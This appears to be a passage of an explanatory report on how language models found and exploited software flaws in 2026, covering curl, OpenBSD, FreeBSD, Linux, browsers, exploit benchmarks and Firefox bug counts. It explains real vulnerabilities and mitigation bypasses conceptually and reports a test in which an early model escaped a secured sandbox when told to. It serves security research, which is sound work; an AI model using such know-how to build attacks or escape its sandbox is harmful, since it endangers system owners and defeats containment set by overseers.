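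AISLE reported a large number of flaws for OpenSSL's January release, but other searchers found flaws that AISLE had not reported. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed a moderate flaw that could make the software accept forged messages. It was in the code for the same type of encrypted message as January's high-severity flaw, and the cause was again a missing check on values in the message. OpenSSL credited another flaw in the June release to Thai Duong of the security company Calif.io, who had worked with Anthropic and its model Claude. The last entry in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, from November 2026, is a low-severity flaw that a Trail of Bits researcher found.

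### Invalid reports and the end of curl's bounties

OpenSSL's advisories show only the reports that succeeded. The maintainers of curl have written much more openly about the ones that did not.

From April 2019, curl paid bounties to people who reported real vulnerabilities. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report without understanding the code, and some people began submitting whatever a model produced. Such a report takes a few minutes to produce, but a maintainer may need hours to establish that the flaw doesn't exist. In an interview for etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that "AI slop and bad reports in general" had been increasing and that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown".

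In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that bounty payments would stop on 31 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said in its new policy that the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems. A bounty rewards correct reports but doesn't penalize wrong ones. If a report takes a minute to generate, a reporter can benefit from sending a hundred bad ones in the hope that one is right, even though this wastes weeks of the maintainers' time.

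Good reports were already arriving alongside the bad ones. According to the interview quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026, Stenberg writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The hundreds of reports from the preceding months had all involved AI to some extent and were typically accurate, though much too long. In *curl up 2026 summary*, from May, Stenberg (2026) put the rate of reports at more than one a day, twice as high as in 2025.

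Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only guessing, but it did not reduce the number of reports. Better models probably explain more of the change. Stenberg notes that reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work, he says, but now takes "a prompt or two". Inventing a flaw is much harder if the report has to include a program that demonstrates it.

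The models also find kinds of bugs that curl's older tools miss. Stenberg observes that they can detect mismatches between comments and code. They can also check code written for computers the project can't test on, and they apply information about other libraries that curl uses.

Some of the vulnerabilities that curl fixed in 2026 would not trigger any sanitizer. One let a website set a cookie that curl would also send to unrelated sites. The site example.co.uk may set a cookie for itself but not for all of co.uk, which thousands of unrelated sites share. curl enforces this by looking up the cookie's domain in a list of shared endings. But if the address ended with a dot, as in "example.co.uk.", the site could set a cookie for "co.uk.", because the lookup did not recognise that ending.

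### What the strongest models found in curl

In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old FFmpeg flaw, used it to scan curl for Stenberg. It was one of the most capable models available at the time. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". Curl's security team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, which it rated as low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also reported about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

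The scan found nothing in the most heavily used parts of curl, such as the code that reads web addresses. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools. Those tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

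Stenberg acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to Mythos, because the easier bugs had already been found with earlier tools and fixed. The result also depended on how one person ran the model on one occasion. The single confirmed flaw from Mythos was a poor guide to how many remained. By late May, halfway through the release cycle, the curl team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project.

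In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner, reported a more serious flaw in curl, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. It was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021. Stenberg had written in May that the last one dated from October 2023.

The flaw arose because curl can run several transfers over one connection. If the server interrupted an upload in an unusual way, curl ended the upload but kept a reference to the memory describing the transfer. The application then freed that memory, and data from the server could replace its contents before curl used it again while shutting down. The server could also learn where things were in memory, which defeats the mitigation that randomizes those locations.

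In practice an attack would probably just crash the program. The attacker would need the victim to upload a file of roughly the right size to the malicious server, and would have to predict how the victim's computer arranges its memory. The curl team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical. Even so, they confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

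The September flaw weakens Stenberg's earlier conclusion, but it doesn't show that the newer models are better in general. Anthropic does not officially say which model its scanner uses. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the Mythos scan missed it.

At the end of October, curl signed up to have OSS Scanner search its code regularly. On 5 November it received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the team checked each claim against the project's own standards.

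| | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed by curl's maintainers | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs at all | 3 | 4 |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities in the table were low severity. The scanner had rated one of its 45 as medium, but the maintainers disagreed.

The scanner's false-alarm rate depends on what counts as a correct report. Of its reports, 91% identified something in the code that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is because the curl team had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability.

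A reproducer shows that curl misbehaves under certain conditions, but someone still has to judge whether those conditions would occur in a real program and whether an attacker would gain anything. Stenberg says that many reports now describe strange combinations of options that no one is likely to use. He says human reporters also often misjudge where a bug becomes a vulnerability.

One of the 45 reports had the problem backwards, and applying its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

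Stenberg still thinks any project that doesn't search its code with AI tools is leaving flaws for attackers to find. But he wrote that curl might reconsider its place in the OSS Scanner programme if the findings remained so trivial.

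## Claude Mythos Preview against operating systems and browsers

The searches of SQLite, OpenSSL and curl mostly tested whether models can find flaws, and only occasionally whether an attacker could use them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported results on both questions for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old FFmpeg flaw. Its researchers tested the model on operating systems and web browsers, and tried its attacks on newly found flaws with all the usual mitigations switched on. Anthropic did not release the model generally, and first gave it to selected companies and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing.

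### How the search worked

Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure for every project:

1. They put the source code and a running copy of the program in a container, an isolated environment without internet access.
2. They asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads data from the internet or checks logins would get a 5.
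3. They started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest ratings. The request was one paragraph long and amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
4. Each agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with steps to reproduce it.
5. A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody.

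Giving each agent its own file kept hundreds of agents from finding the same bug. It probably also made each search easier, since o3 did much better in Heelan's experiment when he gave it less code.

Security contractors then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. In 198 reviewed reports, the contractors chose the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Anthropic paid these contractors, and maintainers can be stricter, as curl's maintainers were with the same model's findings in May.

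In April, outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims because maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the flaws. For some of the rest, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's text. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash to check whether the text has changed since April. A matching hash does not show that the document is correct, or even that it describes a flaw.

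### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge them. Originally, a receiver could only acknowledge everything up to a certain byte. If bytes 11 to 14 of 20 went missing, the sender had to resend everything after byte 10. In 1998, OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement, which lets the receiver report that it has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the holes, here a single one from 11 to 14.

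When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD first deletes from the list any hole that the acknowledged bytes fill. Then, if those bytes start beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap, so OpenBSD adds a hole after the last one in the list. If it has just deleted the only hole, the list is empty, and OpenBSD writes to an invalid address, which crashes the kernel (the core of the operating system).

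One acknowledgement can do both, even though the acknowledged range should have to start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the hole in the example, and after byte 20 to add a new one. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but not the start, and its way of comparing two numbers fails when they are very far apart.

TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits, so they return to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. This works as long as the numbers are within about 2.1 billion of each other, as they always are in real traffic. If they are farther apart, the difference is too large for a signed 32-bit number and changes sign.

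The same thing happens with smaller numbers. Suppose TCP counted only from 0 to 15. A signed 4-bit number covers −8 to 7, so a difference of 8 turns into −8. Let the hole start at 1 and the highest acknowledged byte be 3. An attacker sends an acknowledgement that starts at 9:

- 9 − 1 = 8, which turns into −8, so 9 seems to come before 1 and OpenBSD deletes the hole.
- 9 − 3 = 6, so 9 seems to come after 3 and OpenBSD tries to add a new hole.

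Of the 16 possible starts, only 9 and 10 pass both tests. In general, the number of starts that work equals the distance from the beginning of the hole to the highest acknowledged byte. If that distance is 1,000 bytes, a random 32-bit start has about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of working, and the connection must also have exactly one hole at that moment. A start that narrowly fails runs much the same code as a normal acknowledgement, so a fuzzer would get little feedback. Checking the start of the range would have prevented the crash.

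An attacker could use the flaw to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts TCP connections, but not to take control of it. OpenBSD's auditors had missed it for 27 years. Claude Mythos Preview is a much stronger searcher, yet this was the most critical flaw that Carlini and colleagues found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD. In FreeBSD, the model found a flaw that allowed more than a crash.

### What the OpenBSD search cost

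The thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $20 each. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw includes all of them. If the chance of success was 1 in 1,000 per run, the formula *c*/*p* gives an expected cost of $20,000.

If only one run in a thousand found the flaw, the chance that any given run finds it is very uncertain. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, so the expected cost of finding the flaw could be between $3,600 and $800,000.

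The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500 before anyone checked it. The same $20,000 would pay a specialist for 20 days at the $1,000 a day assumed earlier, far too little time to read an operating system file by file. This comparison excludes the cost of developing the model and of paying contractors to check the reports.

### Which protections held

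The table lists the strongest result that Carlini and colleagues report for each target.

| Target | Strongest reported result | What happened to the protections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, over the network | Crash | The flaw allowed no more than a crash |
| FreeBSD's file server, over the network | Full control | Two standard mitigations did not cover the code |
| Linux, over the network | No working exploit | Layered defences held |
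| Linux, from a user account | Full control | Chains of two to four flaws got past them |
| Major browsers | Code execution, in some cases outside the sandbox | Chains of several flaws got past them |
| A virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language | No working exploit | A flaw in unchecked code allowed a forbidden write |

The FreeBSD flaw was in the operating system's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. It had been there for 17 years and let anyone who could reach the server take full control of it without logging in. The mistake resembles the one in the photo viewer. The server copied part of a login message into a buffer with 96 bytes of space left, but the length check allowed up to 400, so as many as 304 bytes could overwrite adjacent memory.

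This bug was easier to exploit because two of the mitigations described earlier were missing. FreeBSD's compiler setting put a secret number next to the return address only in functions containing arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD also does not shuffle its kernel's code in memory. An attacker still needed an identifier that was hard to guess, but the server gave anyone who asked most of the information needed to work it out.

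Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit within several hours, without human help after the first request. Another company had previously got Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues say they might have assumed from the source code alone that the secret number made the flaw unexploitable. The case shows that defenders need to check whether a mitigation covers the code they rely on it to protect. It is weak evidence that AI can defeat these mitigations, because neither was present.

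Linux had the mitigations in place, and Mythos Preview's success against it depended on where the attack started. The model found many memory errors that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. When it started from an ordinary user account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases.

Each of those attacks combined two, three or four flaws, for example one to reveal the kernel's randomized memory addresses and another to overwrite data there. Mythos Preview also found a case where the kernel, by design, gave an ordinary program one of the kernel's own addresses. The model found suitable combinations only for local attacks, probably because a program running on the machine can make many kinds of request to the kernel, while a remote attacker can only send network traffic.

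The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and used more than half of them to gain full control of a machine. One of these exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. All of the flaws had patches, so these results mainly apply to machines that have not been updated.

Carlini and colleagues report exploits against every major browser but could not publish the details. Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach even after an attacker has taken it over. In one case, the model combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, which was not fully automatic, people worked with the model to develop an exploit that gave the attacker access to the operating system's kernel as soon as someone visited a web page.

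Other tests of sandboxes had mixed results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) says that outside testers gave an early version a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The model found no new way out, although it was good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes. It was still improving when it reached its usage limit, so a longer search might have succeeded. In a separate test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured sandbox, and it did.

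### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort works for AISLE, which sells such a system. He gave eight small or cheap models the flawed FreeBSD function and told them it handled data from the network. All eight found the overflow, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

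The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, traced the whole sequence from the missing check to the crash. Another found part of it, and a third labeled the code robust.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received too much help. The researchers told them where to look and hinted at what kind of bug to expect, whereas Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files.

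A reader gave one of the small models the fixed FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs but also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

False alarms matter because most functions in an operating system are sound. If a model flagged two-thirds of the sound ones, a search of 1,000 functions with one real flaw would produce about 670 false alarms. If each took an hour to check at $100 an hour, checking them all would cost about $67,000, over three times as much as Anthropic's whole OpenBSD search. The rate for sound functions in general is probably lower, because a function that has just been fixed still looks a lot like a flawed one. Fort agrees that such models need a system around them to remove false alarms.

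AISLE later built one. Its *System Over Model* reports finding the FreeBSD flaw by scanning code systematically with similarly small models, without selecting the function by hand. *System Over Model, Tested* independently tried to repeat this, with less clear results. It ran AISLE's tool with two open models on about 50 files, and at first both seemed to miss the flaw. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) also describes a researcher who reproduced such discoveries with commercial models and a specialised workflow. In all of these tests, the searchers knew there was a flaw to find.

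By AISLE's own count, its system and Anthropic's researchers each found three new FreeBSD vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers in the period it compared. This suggests that flaws of this kind could be found without Mythos Preview.

If a very cheap model can spot the FreeBSD flaw when shown the right function, the flaw probably survived for 17 years because few people had examined that function closely. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that models can search files that people would skip on the assumption that someone had already checked them. The OpenBSD flaw is different, because most of the small models failed to understand it even when shown the code that contained it.

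None of Fort's tests required a model to run a working exploit. He acknowledges that the tests do not show small models can find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own. The case for a large gap between Mythos Preview and other models therefore depends mostly on exploitation.

### The Firefox exploit test

Anthropic's best-known figures on exploitation come from Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it found there into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

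According to the system card, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and had five attempts with each group, for a total of 250. The target was the JavaScript engine in a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the sandbox and the browser's other layers of defence. An attacker who succeeded against the real browser in the same way would still have to escape the sandbox.

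Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs. The model could start from one group of crashes and switch to a more promising bug. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs. According to *Section 3*, an annotated online version of the card's chapter on cybersecurity, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or about 11 attempts in 250. The model still achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts.

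Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably. That is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the ratio of 181 to 2 suggests. Mythos Preview also almost always recognised which of many crashes was worth pursuing, which is a useful skill for an attacker.

In a later experiment with a wider range of flaws, Anthropic gave the model 18 recent Firefox security patches. The model produced working exploits for eight of the patched flaws.

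Anthropic's later models have nearly reached the maximum score on the original test. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports 245 full exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test still did not include the sandbox. If these models also relied on the same two bugs, the higher scores mostly show that they exploit those bugs more reliably.

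### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models weaken mitigations that work mainly by making exploits tedious to write. Suppose an exploit requires 40 small adjustments, and each takes an expert half a day. At $1,000 a day, the work costs $20,000, which would deter many attackers. If a model can make each adjustment for $5, the cost falls to $200, and the same mitigation no longer deters those attackers.

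They expect hard barriers to remain useful, such as randomizing the kernel's location in memory and the rule that no part of memory can be both writable and executable. Under that rule, an attacker who places new code in writable memory can't run it there, however often they try.

However, their own Linux attacks got past that second barrier with another flaw that revealed the locations. The barrier may be impassable for an attacker who can only overwrite memory, but for one who can also find a leak, it adds only the cost of finding that leak. Suppose it costs $2,000 to find a flaw that overwrites memory and $3,000 to find one that leaks locations. The attacker can search for them separately, so the total is $5,000. If better models make both searches ten times cheaper, the total falls to $500.

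Two benchmarks from May 2026 help test how well mitigations hold. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues collected 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, they gave the model an input that triggered the flaw and two hours to turn it into an exploit that could read a protected secret. They first ran every task with the main mitigations off, then repeated the successful ones with them on.

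| Model | Successes, mitigations off | Successes, mitigations on | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The mitigations stopped most attacks by every model, but they stopped a smaller share of attacks by the stronger models, which fits the claim that mitigations become less effective as attackers improve. For example, address shuffling sometimes left only a few bits unknown, and agents guessed them. Four unknown bits have only 16 possible values, so this kind of protection mostly just slows attackers down.

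One of GPT-5.4's attacks shows how much the mitigations still matter. The model started from a five-line script that caused an error only in a test version of V8. With the mitigations off, it turned the underlying flaw into a working exploit in 71 minutes for $15.80, but it failed when they were turned back on.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Even with the mitigations off, a second attempt would not always succeed, so some of the decline in the table is probably due to chance. In a separate experiment, Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks after two hours, 30 fewer than in the main experiment. It reached 204 after six hours, so the two-hour limit also understates its ability. Some of the V8 flaws were in a mitigation itself, and switching on a broken mitigation is unlikely to stop an attack on it.

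Mythos Preview obtained the secret 69 more times through a flaw other than the assigned one. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. If a defender patches one flaw in such a program, an attacker may find another nearby.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested fewer flaws under more realistic conditions. Brumley had earlier led the Mayhem team. The researchers gave models 41 known V8 flaws along with the patches that fixed them, and left all of V8's normal mitigations on. They measured progress in five stages:

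1. reaching the faulty code
2. triggering the bug
3. reading or changing memory inside V8's own sandbox
4. reading or changing memory outside it
5. taking control and running the attacker's code

V8's sandbox separates the memory that holds a web page's objects from the rest of the engine's memory. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and could often cause a crash, but almost none got out of this sandbox. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, and it needed OpenAI's agent software to do so. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws.

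*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 flaws in total. This higher number includes attempts in which the test program told the model to keep going or to finish in time. The model had three trials in each of two conditions, and a flaw counted if the model exploited it in at least one of the six.

These results show that V8's sandbox is not a hard barrier against the strongest models. But running code in V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab. Chrome's outer sandbox, which ExploitBench did not test, still separates that tab from the rest of the computer. The models also received the patch, which showed where the flaw was.

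One exploit supports the argument about friction particularly well. Lee had privately discussed an unusual way to exploit a V8 flaw with the author of an existing exploit, and they "quickly dismissed" it because it was too complex. Mythos Preview got it to work. According to Lee, no public information on the technique existed, so the model could not have copied it. The model's exploit worked almost every time, while public exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time.

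Anthropic was involved in both benchmarks. It ran the tests of Mythos Preview itself, and two of its researchers helped write the ExploitGym paper. This involvement is less of a concern for ExploitBench, because a program checks every stage automatically and its developers reviewed the records. In ExploitGym, a Claude model judged whether Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw. The researchers compared 58 such judgements with those of experts and found that Claude was wrong in 2, both times in the attacker's favour.

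Cheng and colleagues write that every model in ExploitGym received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The file might have helped it against GPT-5.5, but is unlikely to explain all of its 157-to-15 lead over Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also concludes from several benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It notes that some early sceptics had tested a weaker version of the model.

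Later models have done better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, or 54%. The model had ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, so it exploited at least 23 of them. Mythos Preview exploited 21, so it succeeded in at most 51% of its attempts.

Exploitation seems to be improving faster than discovery in Anthropic's tests. On about 830 fuzzing harnesses from OSS-Fuzz projects, Mythos 5.1 took control of 17 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. But all three models found a flaw in about 79–80% of trials. Anthropic had chosen harnesses with known crashes, so the models may already have found most of the easy flaws.

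### Memory-safe languages and verified code

Developers can use a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, to prevent memory errors instead of making them harder to exploit. The language's automatic checks would stop the photo viewer from writing past the end of its buffer. Most operating systems and browsers still consist largely of C and C++, which lack these checks.

Anthropic's clearest test of a memory-safe program was on a virtual machine monitor, the software cloud companies use to run many customers' virtual machines on one computer and keep them isolated from each other. A monitor has to work directly with the computer's memory, so parts of its code must bypass the memory-safe language's checks. In Rust, programmers mark such code with the keyword "unsafe".

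Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these unchecked parts that let a customer's virtual machine write to memory on the host computer it should not have been able to access. An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host's software, but the model could not build an exploit that did more. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw might still be useful to an attacker when combined with other flaws.

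The result suggests that memory-safe languages reduce the amount of code in which such flaws can occur. If 3% of a 100,000-line program bypasses the checks, reviewers can focus on 3,000 lines and on the data that the rest of the program passes to those lines. Attackers can focus on the same code, but defenders have a realistic chance of examining all of it first. Anthropic gives only this example and does not say how many memory-safe programs it searched, so the failure to exploit it is weak evidence of how often such attacks would fail.

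V8 provides less encouraging evidence. JavaScript is itself a memory-safe language, so a script on a web page should never be able to access memory directly. V8 has to enforce this, and it also translates scripts into machine code as they run to make them faster. If it wrongly treats a value as text, the machine code may read the wrong memory. GPT-5.4 exploited a mistake of this kind in ExploitGym. Rewriting V8 in Rust would not necessarily prevent such mistakes, because Rust checks V8's own code, not the machine code V8 produces.

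Memory safety also does not prevent logic errors. Mythos Preview found errors in web applications that let strangers make themselves administrators, and errors in cryptography libraries that could let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. Rust programs can contain the same kinds of errors, and these are harder to confirm than memory errors.

Formal verification can also rule out some logic errors. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that its C code does what its specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified code cannot contain an overflow like the one in FreeBSD. An attacker would instead have to look for a mistake in the specification, a fault in the hardware, or a flaw in the unverified programs that run on top of the kernel.

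Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym includes verified software, and Carlini and colleagues do not report a search of seL4. The argument that seL4 would withstand a stronger attacker therefore rests on its proof and the proof's assumptions, rather than on a test by a model like Mythos Preview. Such proofs take so much work to write that developers have mostly reserved them for small programs, so proofs could not quickly replace the mitigations in Linux or Chrome.

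## Firefox and whether repeated searching runs out of bugs

Browsers have no proofs like seL4's, so their developers have to keep finding and fixing bugs in the hope that attackers will eventually have few left to use. This works only if the supply of bugs runs down (depletion). Firefox is a good place to look for depletion because its developer, Mozilla, searched it with successive language models during 2026 and published many of the results.

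### From 22 bugs to 271

Firefox 148, released in February 2026, fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement of both numbers.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure after fixing the first bugs that Anthropic reported. As in Anthropic's own searches, each agent received one file and a short prompt to find a bug in it. Mozilla began with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

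Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla generally does not build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free, for example, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort.

Most of these bugs alone would not be enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker would still be inside the sandbox. Several of the 12 bug reports Mozilla published describe ways out of the sandbox, but these require the attacker to have already taken over a sandboxed process with another bug. The number of complete attacks is therefore far lower than 271. In Anthropic's Firefox exploit test, almost all of the model's successes came from two bugs.

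One of the published bugs resembles the FFmpeg flaw. A cell in a web page's table can span several rows, and Firefox limits this span to what fits in a 16-bit field. But a page can set the span to 0, which means "all the remaining rows". This bypassed the limit, so a table with more than 65,535 rows made the field overflow. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, probably because adding rows, like adding slices in FFmpeg, runs little new code.

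### Why a better search raises the count

Mozilla fixed 20–30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60–70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The increase came from new searches rather than a sudden decline in Firefox's code, and some of the bugs they exposed were 15 or 20 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several other organisations with access to Mythos Preview also found bugs more than ten times faster than before. Their unrelated programs are unlikely to have all deteriorated in the same few weeks.

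The rise from 22 bugs to 271 reflects a larger effort and a better search system as well as a better model. Besides the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, April's total included 41 that outsiders reported and 111 more that Mozilla found itself. About two-thirds of those 111 also came from the new search system, running Mythos Preview or another model. The other 37 or so came from fuzzing and other older techniques. That is more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025, so Mozilla was probably searching harder in general.

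A simple example shows how the count can mislead. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden bugs, its developers add 20 a month, and their search finds 2% of the hidden bugs each month. They find and fix 20 a month, so the number of hidden bugs stays at 1,000. Then a better search starts finding 20% a month:

| | Hidden bugs | Bugs found that month |
|---|---|---|
| Old search | 1,000 | 20 |
| First month of better search | 1,000 | 200 |
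| Second month | 820 | 164 |
| Third month | 676 | 135 |
| After a year | 162 | 32 |
| In the long run | 100 | 20 |

The count is highest when the program is improving fastest. In the long run it returns to its starting level of 20 a month, even though the program has only a tenth as many hidden bugs. A steady count is therefore not a measure of how many bugs remain.

### What depletion would look like

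The most direct test is to search the same code twice with the same model and the same budget, fixing the bugs in between. If the first pass finds 100 bugs and the second finds 50, the model seems to find half of the remaining bugs each time. That suggests there were 200 to begin with. In general, the estimate is

total = (first count)² / (first count − second count)

If the second pass found 90 instead, the estimate would be 1,000, and the search would have barely reduced the supply.

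This method only counts bugs that the model can find, so a program may have run out of bugs that Opus 4.6 can find while still containing hundreds that Mythos Preview can find. A second test is therefore to search again with a stronger model. If it finds many more bugs, only the easier ones were running out, but if it finds few, the program probably has few left that either model can find.

Firefox had not passed the first test with Opus 4.6, and it failed the second in April. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), the collaboration with Anthropic confirmed more than a dozen security issues, and Mozilla's own engineers then found dozens more.

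### The releases after April

The next table compares later releases with earlier months. The totals for Firefox 156 and 161 come from *Релиз Firefox 156* (2026) and *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) on OpenNET, a Russian technology site. The figure for Firefox 151 is less certain because it comes from a reader's quotation beneath OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 151* (2026). *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026), published the day after Firefox 157 was due, gives 76 vulnerabilities. The totals for Firefox 159 and 160 come from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* and Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026).

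Mozilla switched from four-week to two-week releases in September, so the last column gives an approximate weekly rate. The rows for single releases leave out the small updates in between, such as Firefox 150.0.1, which fixed 28 vulnerabilities.

| Period or release | Date | Security fixes | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical month | 2025 | 20–30 | 5–7 |
| All April releases | April 2026 | 423 | 99 |
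| Firefox 151 | 19 May | 154 | 39 |
| Firefox 156 | 15 September | 74 | 37 |
| Firefox 157 | 29 September | 76 | 38 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | 84 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | over 100 | over 50 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 | 55 |

The rate more than doubled in October, after numbers up to September that might suggest the supply of bugs was running down. Part of this rise may come from a change in counting. Mozilla used to group the memory-safety bugs it found itself under a few CVE numbers, but its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) announces that each bug now gets its own entry. If the September totals counted a group as one vulnerability, they are too low. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves, so the number of CVEs is a poor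 measure of security.

The counting change does not affect the comparison between April and late October, because April's total of 423 already counted individual bugs. By that count, Firefox 159 fixed bugs at 85% of April's weekly rate. The bugs were also about as serious, with Mozilla rating 108 of the 167 (65%) as high severity, compared with 66% of the 271 in April.

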